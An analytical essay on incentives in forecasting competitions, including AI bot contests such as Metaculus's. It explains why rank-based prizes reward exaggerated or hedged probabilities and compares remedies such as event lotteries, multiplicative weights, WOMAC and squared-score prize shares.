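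| Limit | Chance of the bonus, reporting 0.70 | Reporting 0.80 | Reporting 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.095 | 0.1% | 4% | 12% |
| 0.215 | 94% | 87% | 76% |

Exaggerating helps under the strict limit because the forecaster needs luck to meet it, and exaggerating makes a very good score more likely. The cautious report does best under the generous limit, which is easy to meet unless the forecaster is unlucky.

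A prize for rank also has a threshold, set by the other forecasters' scores. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) prove in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* that no fixed rule for picking a winner from the forecasts and outcomes can always make the honest report strictly the best one. With a given set of events and rivals, such a rule can produce only a finite number of results, while the forecaster can choose from infinitely many probabilities, so different reports must sometimes give exactly the same chance of winning.

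Counting the questions each forecaster wins is even worse. On a yes-or-no question, the forecaster closer to the outcome wins, by any margin. Anyone who thinks an event is more likely than not will therefore want to report a higher probability than the rival, most safely by reporting 1. If every event has a true probability of 0.8 and the rival honestly reports 0.80, a forecaster who always reports 1 expects to win 24 questions out of 30, but has a worse expected Brier score (0.20, compared with the rival's 0.16).

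### Lichtendahl and Winkler's game

The economists' standard model of this problem is a game that Lichtendahl and Winkler published in 2007. As Witkowski and colleagues describe it, two forecasters each report a probability for a single event. Each values both a payment set by a proper scoring rule and a bonus for scoring better than the other. The bonus may be a prize or prestige, and a parameter sets how much it matters relative to the payment. The main finding is that forecasters who care about their rank typically want to report more extreme probabilities than they believe.

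Witkowski and colleagues illustrate the incentive with two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80% chance of happening and one who believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she instead reports just above 90%, she wins if it happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance.

A small bonus is enough to tempt her to exaggerate. Suppose the payment falls by one unit when the Brier score rises from 0 to 1. Raising her forecast from 0.80 to just above 0.90 lowers her expected payment by about 0.01 units and raises her chance of the bonus by 60 percentage points. The move is therefore worthwhile if the bonus exceeds 0.01/0.6, or about 0.017 units, which is a sixtieth of the difference in payment between a perfect score and the worst possible one. Her rival can work this out too, and so has a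 reason to forecast even higher.

When only the bonus matters, forecasters can have reason to report probabilities they don't believe. In *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) solve the case in which one forecaster knows the true probability and the other knows only that yes and no are equally likely beforehand. If the true probability is 0.2, the informed forecaster reports 0, and the uninformed one picks 0 or 1 at random. Neither can do better by changing their report, and the informed forecaster wins 65% of the time. The organiser learns only whether the informed forecaster believes the probability is above or below 0.5.

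Their solution for two events is already much more complicated, with both forecasters choosing at random among several pairs of reports. The solution for larger contests is unknown.

Some forecasters act on these incentives. Each year the data-science platform Kaggle runs a contest to predict the results of a US college basketball tournament with statistical models. Andrew Landgraf, who won in 2017, told Kaggle that he had modelled the other entrants' likely submissions as well as the games. He then searched for the submission most likely to finish in the top five, the places that won prizes. An AI developer could now do the same with far less effort, since a language model can write both models and run the search.

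### Gambling when behind, caution when ahead

When forecasts come in rounds and everyone can see the standings, the best report also depends on the forecaster's position. Suppose one question is left, the leader and the runner-up both believe the probability of yes is 0.8, and the leader reports 0.8. If the runner-up also reports 0.8, the gap stays the same and the leader wins.

If the event in the last question has an 80% chance of happening and the leader reports 0.80, a runner-up who trails by 0.03 in total Brier score can win by reporting above 0.90, provided the event happens. A runner-up who trails by 0.30 can win only if the event doesn't happen, because even a report of 1 gains only 0.04 if it does. A report of 0.55 would then gain 0.34, which is enough to win, but the chance of this is only 20%. A forecaster who is far behind may therefore do best by giving the likelier outcome a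 lower probability than they believe it has.

The leader has the opposite aim and wants to copy the runner-up as closely as possible, because the gap can't change if they both give the same forecast. MacKay was leading York's first tournament with a few matches to go. He used more cautious probabilities than the ones he had calculated, and noticed that they were almost the same as the bookmakers'. The colleague in second place turned out to have been submitting probabilities taken from the bookmakers' odds all along. MacKay won by an average of 0.002 per match.

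AI developers can use the same tactics. Metaculus released new questions throughout its spring 2026 contest and let developers change their bots at any time. A developer whose bot was in 15th place in the last month could have made all its forecasts more extreme, though nobody seems to have reported doing so.

### Does honesty return with more questions?

Aldous wrote that honesty is best in the long run, and many organisers assume that a contest with enough questions rewards honest forecasts. Monroe and colleagues say nobody had properly analysed this assumption before, and they find that it holds only under some conditions.

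In a long contest, a forecaster wins the prize only by beating the rival's total. Because the results of the other questions are still uncertain, the chance of winning rises gradually rather than abruptly with the forecaster's score on any one question. If we plot the chance of winning against that score, we get part of an S-shaped curve.

In the middle of the S, where the two forecasters are about level, the curve is almost straight. The reward rises roughly in proportion to the score, so the honest report is close to the best one. At the bottom, where the forecaster is far behind, the curve bends upward. A gain in score there raises the chance of winning by more than an equal loss lowers it, so taking risks improves the forecaster's chances. At the top, where the forecaster is far ahead, the curve flattens, so it is better to avoid risks.

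Monroe and colleagues turn the first case into a theorem. It applies to two forecasters under the Brier score, and the main conditions are as follows:

- The forecaster is unsure what the rival will report, and every question adds some uncertainty to the difference between their scores.
- The total score difference has a standard deviation above 4.
- The forecaster's chance of winning is neither very low nor very high, roughly between 20% and 80%.

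Under these conditions, there is a limit to how far the forecaster's best report on any question can be from their belief. In a typical contest with N questions, that limit shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/4) or faster, so halving it can take 16 times as many questions.

The paper calls its conditions reasonable for real contests, but the second one requires many questions. If the score difference on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.1, the total over N questions has a standard deviation of 0.1√N, which exceeds 4 only with more than 1,600 questions. Even with a standard deviation of 0.2 per question, the theorem applies only with more than 400. It doesn't cover shorter contests, though forecasters may well be nearly honest in those too.

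The third condition is a problem in long contests. If one forecaster is slightly better, that forecaster's lead becomes more certain as the questions accumulate, and eventually the other has almost no chance of winning. The theorem therefore covers contests long enough for the scores to be uncertain by several points, but not so long that the better forecaster is sure to win.

It also doesn't cover large fields. Monroe and colleagues expect forecasts to move away from honest ones quickly as the number of contestants grows, because each contestant must beat the best of the others. Wilson counts 274 bots in Metaculus's summer 2026 contest. Nearly all of them have far less than a 20% chance of winning, which puts them at the bottom of the S, where taking risks helps.

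In the example with 20 identical rivals, if there are 100 questions instead of 30, a report of 0.90 beats the honest 0.80 only about 8% of the time. A report of 0.81 beats it 46% of the time, while an honest report wins 1 time in 21. The exaggeration that gives the best chance of winning shrinks as the number of questions grows, but some exaggeration still helps.

### When the best forecaster should hedge

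Monroe and colleagues also found a case in which honest reporting is not the best strategy, however many questions there are. One forecaster knows whether each event's true probability is p or 1 − p. The others know nothing and report 0.5. The informed forecaster does better by hedging, which means reporting a probability closer to 0.5 than the true one.

The rule about observed frequencies explains why. Suppose there are 30 questions and the informed forecaster knows that each has a likely side with a probability of 0.8. If she reports 0.80 for that side, she beats the others if it comes up more than 65% of the time, which is halfway between 0.50 and 0.80. If she hedges and reports 0.65, it only has to come up more than 57.5% of the time. Hedging reduces her chance of losing from 2.6% to 0.3%. It worsens her expected Brier score by 0.0225 per question, but she is still well ahead on average.

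If the others were certain to report 0.5, reporting 0.51 would be even safer for her. The paper's theorem uses the halfway point because that report still works if the others stray slightly from 0.5. For example, when the true probability is 0.9 and there are at least 32 events, reporting 0.7 beats any set of reports within a root-mean-square distance of 0.04 of the truth. The result holds no matter how many events are added, so the contest has no equilibrium in which everyone is approximately honest.

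When the best forecaster is far ahead of everyone else, hedging makes them more likely to win, so the organiser loses only the accurate probabilities. Monroe and colleagues think this case is rare. They expect a group of good forecasters with many weaker ones behind them, and in such a field even the good ones have a reason to exaggerate.

### When the platform's own score is improper

A flaw in the scoring rule can also reward exaggeration. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* examined a rule used by Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. The rule averages a forecaster's Brier score over the days a question is open. If the event happens early, the question closes, and the average over those few days counts as much as an average over the full period would have.

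Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening in the first half of the period and can't happen after that. A forecaster who says 60% during the first half and 0% afterwards has an expected score of 0.168. One who says 75% during the first half and 0% afterwards has a better expected score, 0.150. Under the ordinary Brier score, the honest 60% forecast does better, with an expected score of 0.240 compared with 0.2625 for the exaggerated one.

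*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* adds that this flaw casts some doubt on well-known findings in favour of extremizing, which means pushing the average of many people's forecasts towards 0 or 1, for example from 70% to 85%. The Good Judgment Project won its tournament partly by extremizing, and the tournament used a score with the flaw. Good Judgment replied that it had told the organisers about the problem at the time, but that the other participants voted against correcting it. The paper's guess is that the effect on the findings was small, which seems plausible given the project's large lead.

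### Selection without intent

An overconfident AI system can top a leaderboard even if nobody designed it to, because a contest rewards whatever happened to score well. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* notes that forecasters who distort their probabilities by habit can rise to the top just like those who do it on purpose.

The paper simulated 10,000 tournaments, each with ten yes-or-no questions and four kinds of forecaster. Ten skilled forecasters made small errors and reported honestly. Ten equally skilled ones pushed every forecast slightly towards 0% or 100%. Five more took the question on which they were closest to 50% and moved their forecast to 0% or 100% at random. The last ten were unskilled, with errors up to four times as large. Those who gambled on one question reached the top five most often, followed by the unskilled forecasters, the ones who pushed every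 forecast, and then the honest skilled forecasters.

The random gamble works because it does little expected harm to the score relative to its effect on the ranking. Moving a 50% forecast to 0% or 100% at random improves its Brier score by 0.25 half the time and worsens it by 0.75 otherwise. A forecaster can do this without knowing anything about the question. The unskilled forecasters succeed through the same unintended luck seen earlier in Aldous's large fields of contestants.

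In another of the paper's simulations, 100 forecasters answered 30 questions that asked for a whole probability distribution. The one who gave the exact true distribution reached the top five about 10% of the time. Forecasters who slightly misplaced its centre got there about 15% of the time, and many of them were simply less skilled.

A developer who tests several versions of an AI system and keeps the best is running a small contest. Suppose six versions all rate the same events as likely but assign them different probabilities, and the developer scores them on 30 independent questions with true probabilities of 0.8. The version whose forecasts are closest to the observed frequency wins.

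| Version's forecast | Chance of the best score |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 13% |
| 0.75 | 26% |
| 0.80 | 18% |
| 0.85 | 30% |
| 0.90 | 8% |
| 0.95 | 4% |

The developer picks the calibrated version only 18% of the time, an overconfident one 43% of the time, and an underconfident one 39% of the time, so the errors lean only slightly toward overconfidence.

When events are rare, choosing the version with the best score strongly favours extreme forecasts. If three versions of a system forecast 0%, 2% and 5% for each of 30 events whose true probability is 2%, the 0% version has the best score 55% of the time, the correct one 33% and the cautious one 12%. A developer who repeatedly tunes a system on small sets of such questions will therefore tend to push its low probabilities towards zero. The developer may not notice the mistake until a set includes a rare event that happened, and by then people may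 be relying on the system.

### Do bot makers extremize?

Some bots extremize their forecasts, meaning they push probabilities closer to 0% or 100%, but the evidence suggests that this rarely helps their average score. Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best spring 2026 survey* compared developers' answers with their bots' results in the spring contest. Among 41 bots, those whose code extremized their forecasts tended to have lower average peer scores (correlation −0.30, 95% interval about −0.56 to 0.01). The p-value was 0.055 before correction and 0.365 after correction for the 33 bot features Metaculus tested, so the result is at most a hint that extremizing lowers scores.

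Even a firm negative correlation would not show that extremizing is a bad way to win, because the survey used average scores, and exaggeration is expected to lower the average while raising the chance of an exceptional result. A better test would check whether extremizing bots are overrepresented among both the best and the worst, but 41 bots are too few for that.

Developers also have an honest reason to extremize. Many bots average several forecasts, and when each forecaster has only part of the evidence, the average is often too close to 50%. Pushing it outwards then brings the report closer to what the evidence supports. Witkowski and colleagues note that methods which do this consistently beat simple averaging in practice.

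The developers quoted in Metaculus' *Strategy advice from AI forecasting bot makers spring 2026* discuss extremizing in these terms, and none describes it as a bid for a prize. One dropped both extremizing and an adjustment in the opposite direction halfway through the season because they seemed to do more harm than good. Another tried extremizing and removed it. A third had placed 20th in the previous contest with a simple bot, then fell to about 63rd after adding extremizing and several other features. The developer partly blamed extremizing, but the bot probably also missed questions because it did not forecast when it had too little research. A fourth built adjustable extremizing into a simplified bot and did better than before, though a newer model may explain the improvement.

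Other developers cap their bots' forecasts, for example at 95%. This limits the loss when a bot misreads a question and is nearly certain of the wrong answer. On Metaculus's scale, reducing a forecast from 99% to 95% lowers the score by about 4 points if the bot is right and raises it by about 161 if the bot is wrong, so the cap improves the average score if more than about 1 in 40 of those forecasts are wrong.

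The evidence on capping is mixed. Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say* reports that, among prize winners in autumn 2025, capping had a correlation of 0.48 with score, the strongest of any feature examined. In the spring survey, which was not limited to winners, the correlation was −0.03. The autumn result may have been luck, since the strongest of many correlations is likely to be exaggerated.

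In the clearest case of developers exploiting the score, Metaculus found that some bots put all their probability on whole numbers when a question allowed decimals but the answer had to be a whole number, such as a count of aircraft deliveries. The score depends on how concentrated the probability is around the answer, so a row of narrow spikes scores higher than a smooth curve that reflects the same knowledge. People entering forecasts by hand could not easily draw such spikes. Metaculus now gives these questions a fixed list of possible answers, which removes the advantage.

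## Which prizes and rankings keep honest forecasts worthwhile?

An organiser can remove the incentive to exaggerate by paying every forecaster a fixed sum plus a fixed multiple of a proper score. This works for any number of questions, regardless of what other forecasters report.

### Payment in proportion to the score

Such payments are rare outside experimental labs. Witkowski and colleagues explain that one large prize attracts more publicity than many small ones, and that paying a single winner saves transaction costs and sometimes avoids legal trouble.

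Proportional payment also divides the pool among many bots, so better forecasts earn little extra. Metaculus's spring 2026 contest had a $50,000 pool and 111 bots from outside developers. If all its questions had been yes-or-no, it could have paid each bot $450 × (1 − B), where B is the bot's average Brier score, without exceeding the pool. A bot that always said 0.5 would have earned $337.50. A bot that always gave the true probability would have earned, on average, only $4.50 more than one whose forecasts were all off by 0.1. With 297 independent questions and true probabilities of 0.8, luck would have given the more accurate bot's payment a standard deviation of about $6, which is larger than that advantage.

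The organiser could raise the stakes by paying only for improvement over some reference, such as the market price, but then some forecasters would owe money. Cancelling their debts would make zero the minimum payment, which would give forecasters a reason to gamble. The log score makes this problem worse because it has no lower limit.

Honest reporting is also the best strategy only for a forecaster who values every extra dollar equally. Suppose one question pays $1 × (1 − Brier score), and a forecaster is risk-averse, so that four times the money is only twice as good to her. If she believes the probability is 0.8, her best report is about 0.74, because reports closer to 0.5 make the payment less uncertain. This effect largely disappears over many questions with small stakes.

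### The event lottery

Witkowski and colleagues turn the score into a chance of winning one fixed prize. Attitudes to risk then stop mattering, since anyone who wants the prize prefers a higher chance of getting it. Let Rᵢ be 1 minus forecaster i's Brier score on a single question with n forecasters. The forecaster wins the prize with probability

1/n + (1/n)(Rᵢ − the average R of the other forecasters).

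Everyone starts with an equal chance, which rises or falls depending on how their score compares with the others' scores. The chances always add up to 1, and none is negative because R lies between 0 and 1.

An example from Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, shows the difference this makes. An event has a true probability of 0.5. Alice reports 0.5, Bob 0.9 and Charlie 0.1. If the best score wins, Alice can't win, because Bob beats her if the event happens and Charlie beats her if it doesn't. The lottery gives them these chances:

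| Forecaster | Report | R if it happens | Chance of the prize | R if it doesn't | Chance of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.5 | 0.75 | 38.7% | 0.75 | 38.7% |
| Bob | 0.9 | 0.99 | 50.7% | 0.19 | 10.7% |
| Charlie | 0.1 | 0.19 | 10.7% | 0.99 | 50.7% |

Averaged over the two outcomes, Alice is the most likely winner of the lottery, with a 38.7% chance compared with 30.7% each for Bob and Charlie. Reporting 1 would raise her chance from 0 to 50% in the ordinary contest but lower it to 30.3% in the lottery.

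The lottery is truthful because Alice's report affects only her own R, whose expected value is highest when she reports honestly. Dividing each score by the sum of all the scores would not be truthful, even though the chances would still add up to 1. The sum depends on the outcome, so the same score would give a higher chance of winning after some outcomes than after others.

With several questions, the organiser can draw one at random and run the lottery on it. Forecasters still do best by reporting honestly, even if the questions are related. But no forecaster's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, however many questions there are, so the best of 111 bots would win at most 1.8% of the time. The expected prize also varies as little with accuracy as it does under proportional payment. With a $50,000 prize and 111 bots, a bot that is off by 0.1 on every question again loses $4.50 in expected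 prize money.

Witkowski and colleagues therefore propose a version that runs a separate lottery for each question. The winner of each lottery gets a point, and the forecaster with the most points gets the prize. If the questions are independent, the most accurate forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches 1 as the number of questions grows.

Honest forecasting is the best strategy in this version only if forecasters believe that outcomes and their rivals' forecasts are independent across questions. Then a higher chance of a point always means a higher chance of the prize, and a forecaster can consider each question separately. If several questions depend on one ceasefire, she might expect a close contest if it holds and a hopeless one if it collapses. A point would then help her win only if the ceasefire holds, so she would do best to forecast as though it will. The organiser must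 also delay the draws until all the forecasts are in, so that forecasters can't respond to the standings.

### The price of the lottery in questions

On 100 questions with true probabilities of 0.5, a perfect forecaster has about an 84% chance of beating a rival who is always off by 0.1, if the best score wins. In the lottery version, she has a 50.5% chance of winning each point, so her chance of winning the prize falls to about 54%. She would need 10,000 questions to get back to 84%.

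Picking the best forecaster is harder in a large field. Frongillo and colleagues consider one perfect forecaster among many terrible ones, who give 0% to events that always happen. With 100 forecasters and 100 questions, the perfect one gets two points on average and each of the others gets about one, but more than 80% of the time at least one of those 99 gets four or more. The paper proves that the number of questions needed must grow at least in proportion to n log n, where n is the number of forecasters, and that this also applies to a broader class of truthful contests that award one point per question.

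To do better, Frongillo and colleagues give up exact honesty. They borrow a family of algorithms from online learning, the study of how to choose repeatedly among advisers. The simplest, called multiplicative weights, gives each forecaster a weight of

exp(η × total of R over all questions),

and picks the winner with probability proportional to these weights. The organiser chooses the constant η. One question can change a forecaster's total by at most 1, so if η is 0.025, it can change their weight by at most about 2.5%. Over such a small range, the chance of winning rises almost in a straight line with the score, so only a small distortion can pay off. For any η below 0.25, a report further than 4η from the forecaster's belief is always worse than some other report, whatever the rivals do. With η at 0.025, that limit is 0.1.

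The next table compares the methods. The middle column applies the paper's formulas, which guarantee a 95% chance of choosing someone whose average squared error is within 0.1 of the best. The last column estimates how many questions each method needs for a 95% chance of choosing a perfect forecaster over a rival who is off by 0.1, when true probabilities are 0.5 and both report honestly.

| Method | Guarantee, 100 forecasters | Estimate, two forecasters |
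|---|---|---|
| Best score wins, if everyone is honest | 1,520 | 270 |
| Point lotteries | 444,000 | 27,000 |
| Multiplicative weights | 166,000 | 12,000 |

The guarantees cover the worst case, so most contests would need far fewer questions. They also apply to a very large gap of 0.1 in squared error, which is the difference between a perfect forecaster and one who is off by 0.32 every time. Guaranteeing a gap of 0.01 would take 100 times as many questions. The estimate for multiplicative weights uses an η of 0.025, while the guarantee uses 0.0025.

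Witkowski and colleagues' original guarantee for the point lotteries required a number of questions that grew with the square of the number of forecasters, which would be 17.6 million here. Frongillo and colleagues proved that 444,000 questions are enough. For multiplicative weights, the requirement grows only with the logarithm of the number of forecasters, as it does when everyone is honest and the best score wins. Frongillo and colleagues conclude that strategic behaviour raises the requirement by no more than a constant factor. But that factor is about 100, which is too large to ignore in a contest with 300 questions. With η at 0.0025 and two forecasters, one with a perfect score on 100 questions would beat one with the worst possible score only 56% of the time.

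The proof for multiplicative weights also assumes that forecasters wouldn't change their beliefs if they saw their rivals' reports. The event lottery's guarantee holds without this assumption.

### Choosing a winner without a lottery

Srinivasan and colleagues wanted a rule that always picks the same winner from the same forecasts and outcomes. Their method, WOMAC, scores forecasters against the forecasts of their most accurate peers. In their preferred version, the organiser sets one forecaster aside, ranks the rest by Brier score, and averages the forecasts of roughly the top 5% on each question. The penalty for the forecaster set aside is the squared distance between their forecasts and those averages. The organiser repeats this for everyone, and the forecaster with the lowest total penalty wins.

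Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.05 and happens anyway. A forecaster who said 0.06 would get a Brier penalty of 0.88. If the best peers averaged 0.04, the WOMAC penalty would be 0.0004, which removes most of the effect of bad luck on the score.

The paper tested this on two human tournaments, one with 1,683 people and 50 questions and the other with 304 people and 58 questions. The team scored people on 5 to 40 of the questions and compared the results with their Brier scores on ten others. In both tournaments, WOMAC scores predicted the later Brier scores better than earlier Brier scores did. This is good evidence that WOMAC gets more information from a small number of questions, but the forecasts were old, so they don't show how people would behave if they knew the rule.

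The theory of incentives is also incomplete. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if the organiser scores forecasts against the true probabilities, under assumptions that include independent questions and independent errors. Nobody can run that contest on yes-or-no events, and the proof doesn't cover WOMAC, which only estimates the true probabilities. The guarantee is also weaker than the lottery's, because honesty is a forecaster's best strategy only if the others are honest too.

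WOMAC could be a poor fit for AI contests. If the best bots all forecast 0.7 because they read the same news, and one bot finds evidence that the probability is really 0.9, that bot gets a penalty of 0.04 for forecasting 0.9, whatever the outcome. Its developer would score better by reporting 0.7. The paper argues that choosing peers by their results keeps weak forecasters from setting the standard. That doesn't help when the strongest forecasters share an error, and the evidence on AI systems suggests that they often do.

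### How Metaculus divides its prizes

Srinivasan and colleagues know of no meaningful competition that has used either kind of lottery. Metaculus instead divides the prize pool among many entrants. According to its *Scores FAQ*, it ranks entrants by the sum of their peer scores and pays each a share of the pool proportional to the square of that sum. Entrants with a negative sum get nothing, and tournaments ending after June 1, 2025 pay no prizes below $50. Metaculus can give less weight to closely related questions.

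Metaculus decided against making tournament prizes proportional to total scores because everyone would get a very small share, according to Sylvain's *New Tournament Scoring*. In tests on past tournaments, prizes proportional to the square of the total score would have given the best forecaster 21% of the pool on average and the top ten 73%. Under the previous rule, which used the exponential of the score, those figures were 41% and 61%. With enough questions, an exponential rule gives nearly the whole pool to one person.

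Sylvain's *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores* works through a contest with 30 questions and a $1,000 prize pool. The last column here shows the payouts if the pool were divided in proportion to the positive totals.

| Forecaster | Total peer score | Prize under the square | Prize in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1,200 | $762 | $571 |
| Equally good, joined halfway | 600 | $190 | $286 |
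| Good | 300 | $48 | $143 |
| Bad | −600 | $0 | $0 |
| Poor | −1,500 | $0 | $0 |

In the AI contest for the fourth quarter of 2024, the winner scored a total of 4,020 and the runner-up 2,737, a ratio of about 1.5. Metaculus paid them $9,658 and $4,477, a ratio of about 2.2.

Squaring rewards variance as well as accuracy, because the expected square of a total is the square of its expected value plus its variance. How much this matters depends on the bot's position. Suppose a bot believes an event has a probability of 0.7, its rivals typically say 0.5, and the contest has 300 independent questions on which its peer scores have a standard deviation of 30 points. If its share of the pool is small, its most profitable report is roughly as follows:

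| Total score the bot expects | Most profitable report |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 |
| 600 | 0.73 |
| 4,000 | 0.705 |

Metaculus calls its rule "essentially proper" when there are enough independent questions, which seems right for the strongest bots. A bot that expects more than a quarter of the pool even has a slight reason to be cautious, because each further gain in its score adds less to its share. The average bot has a modest incentive to take risks with 300 questions. Under the same rule, that incentive would be more than twice as strong with 60 questions, the number in Metaculus's two-week MiniBench contests.

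This is still much better than a winner-take-all contest. At least 29 of the developers who answered Metaculus' *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey* had won prizes in the autumn 2025 contest. A developer with a bot in 15th place can earn a little more by forecasting a little better, and doesn't need to gamble on reaching the top.

### Rules about participation

Ranking by average score gives forecasters a reason to skip hard questions. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* shows that someone with an average Brier score of 0.16 should skip every question with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, even if they know the exact probability, because answering would worsen their expected average.

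Metaculus ranks bots by the sum of their peer scores and counts a skipped question as zero. In its spring 2026 contest, a bot that answered only 51 questions came 41st, although its average score would have put it in the top five. Metaculus says that using the sum reduces the noise from bots that were lucky on a few questions. Prizes are proportional to the square of the sum, so a bot that answers half the questions earns about a quarter of what it would have earned by answering them all.

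The drawback is that copying the crowd becomes worthwhile, because the crowd's average forecast usually scores better than the average forecaster. Bosse reports that under the original 2021 prize rule, a bot that copied the community forecast on every question would have won one tournament and about 15% of its prize pool. Metaculus responded by hiding the community forecast for an initial period.

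AI contests also need a limit on entries. Developers can easily copy a bot, and in an event lottery with n entries, each copy adds a chance of about 1/n of winning before any questions resolve. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* allows each user only one bot that can win prizes. This stops developers from using copies to win more prize money, but they can still use them to improve their chance of topping the leaderboard.

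### Objections and partial remedies

The organiser can keep the lottery separate from the evaluation, so that the draw affects who is paid but adds no noise to a comparison that already has too few questions. The organiser still has everyone's forecasts and can compare them using paired score differences and intervals. If the lottery makes the forecasts more honest, this comparison improves. A developer who had the best score and lost the draw may still find the lottery arbitrary.

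Publishing that comparison, however, brings back the reward for coming first. Metaculus named the winners of its *AI Forecasting Benchmark* for the fourth quarter of 2024, with medals for the top three, and a company can use such a result to attract customers. If first place brings a start-up $10,000 worth of publicity, a distortion that raises its chance of finishing first by one percentage point is worth $100. Being off by 0.1 on every question costs $4.50 under the $450 payments described earlier, and no affordable change to the prize formula would outweigh the $100 gain.

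*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* suggests keeping winners anonymous, though it acknowledges that cash prizes might then have to be larger. Anonymity is harder for AI companies to accept than for hobbyists, because the companies often enter for publicity.

The paper's other proposals have drawbacks too. It suggests awarding lottery tickets based on scores, but warns that if better forecasts earn few extra tickets, people have little reason to work hard, and if they earn many, people are again tempted to gamble. It also recommends basing prizes on many questions. In its simulation with five questions and 30 rivals, a perfect forecaster could raise her chance of a top-three finish from 13.5% to 17.3% by distorting two forecasts. With about ten questions, distorting a single forecast helped her much less. Forecasters had to give a whole probability distribution for each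 question, so the result may not carry over to yes-or-no questions, and the simulation provides little evidence about contests with many more forecasters.

To stop people choosing easy questions, an organiser could require everyone to answer every question, or enter the community median for anyone who doesn't answer. Entering the median removes the reward for copying it, but also gives less credit to those who forecast first.

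Competition for rank also discourages forecasters from sharing what they know. The paper cites one of Metaculus's ten best forecasters, who said they had started commenting less, especially in tournaments with cash prizes. It proposes paying a group according to the accuracy of its combined forecast, though members could then leave the work to others. It also describes paying each forecaster for both their own score and the score of everyone's combined forecast. This encourages sharing only if the organiser pays each forecaster the resulting amount directly. If the amounts only determine shares of a fixed pool, forecasters compete again, but without a fixed pool the sponsor can't know the total cost in advance.

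Some organisers reward information separately from accuracy. A 2025 student contest run with the research organisation RAND offered $7,000 for accuracy and $3,000 for thoughtful comments, according to Metaculus. In the AI contests, bots must post their reasoning with every forecast, and developers must be willing to share their code or describe how it works.

When reputation tempts entrants to exaggerate their forecasts, a more practical remedy than anonymity may be to group entrants whose scores are too close to separate and list each group alphabetically. In spring 2026, that could have put all of the top ten bots in one group. A bot well inside the group would gain nothing from gambling for first place, but one just below the cut-off could still gain by exaggerating.
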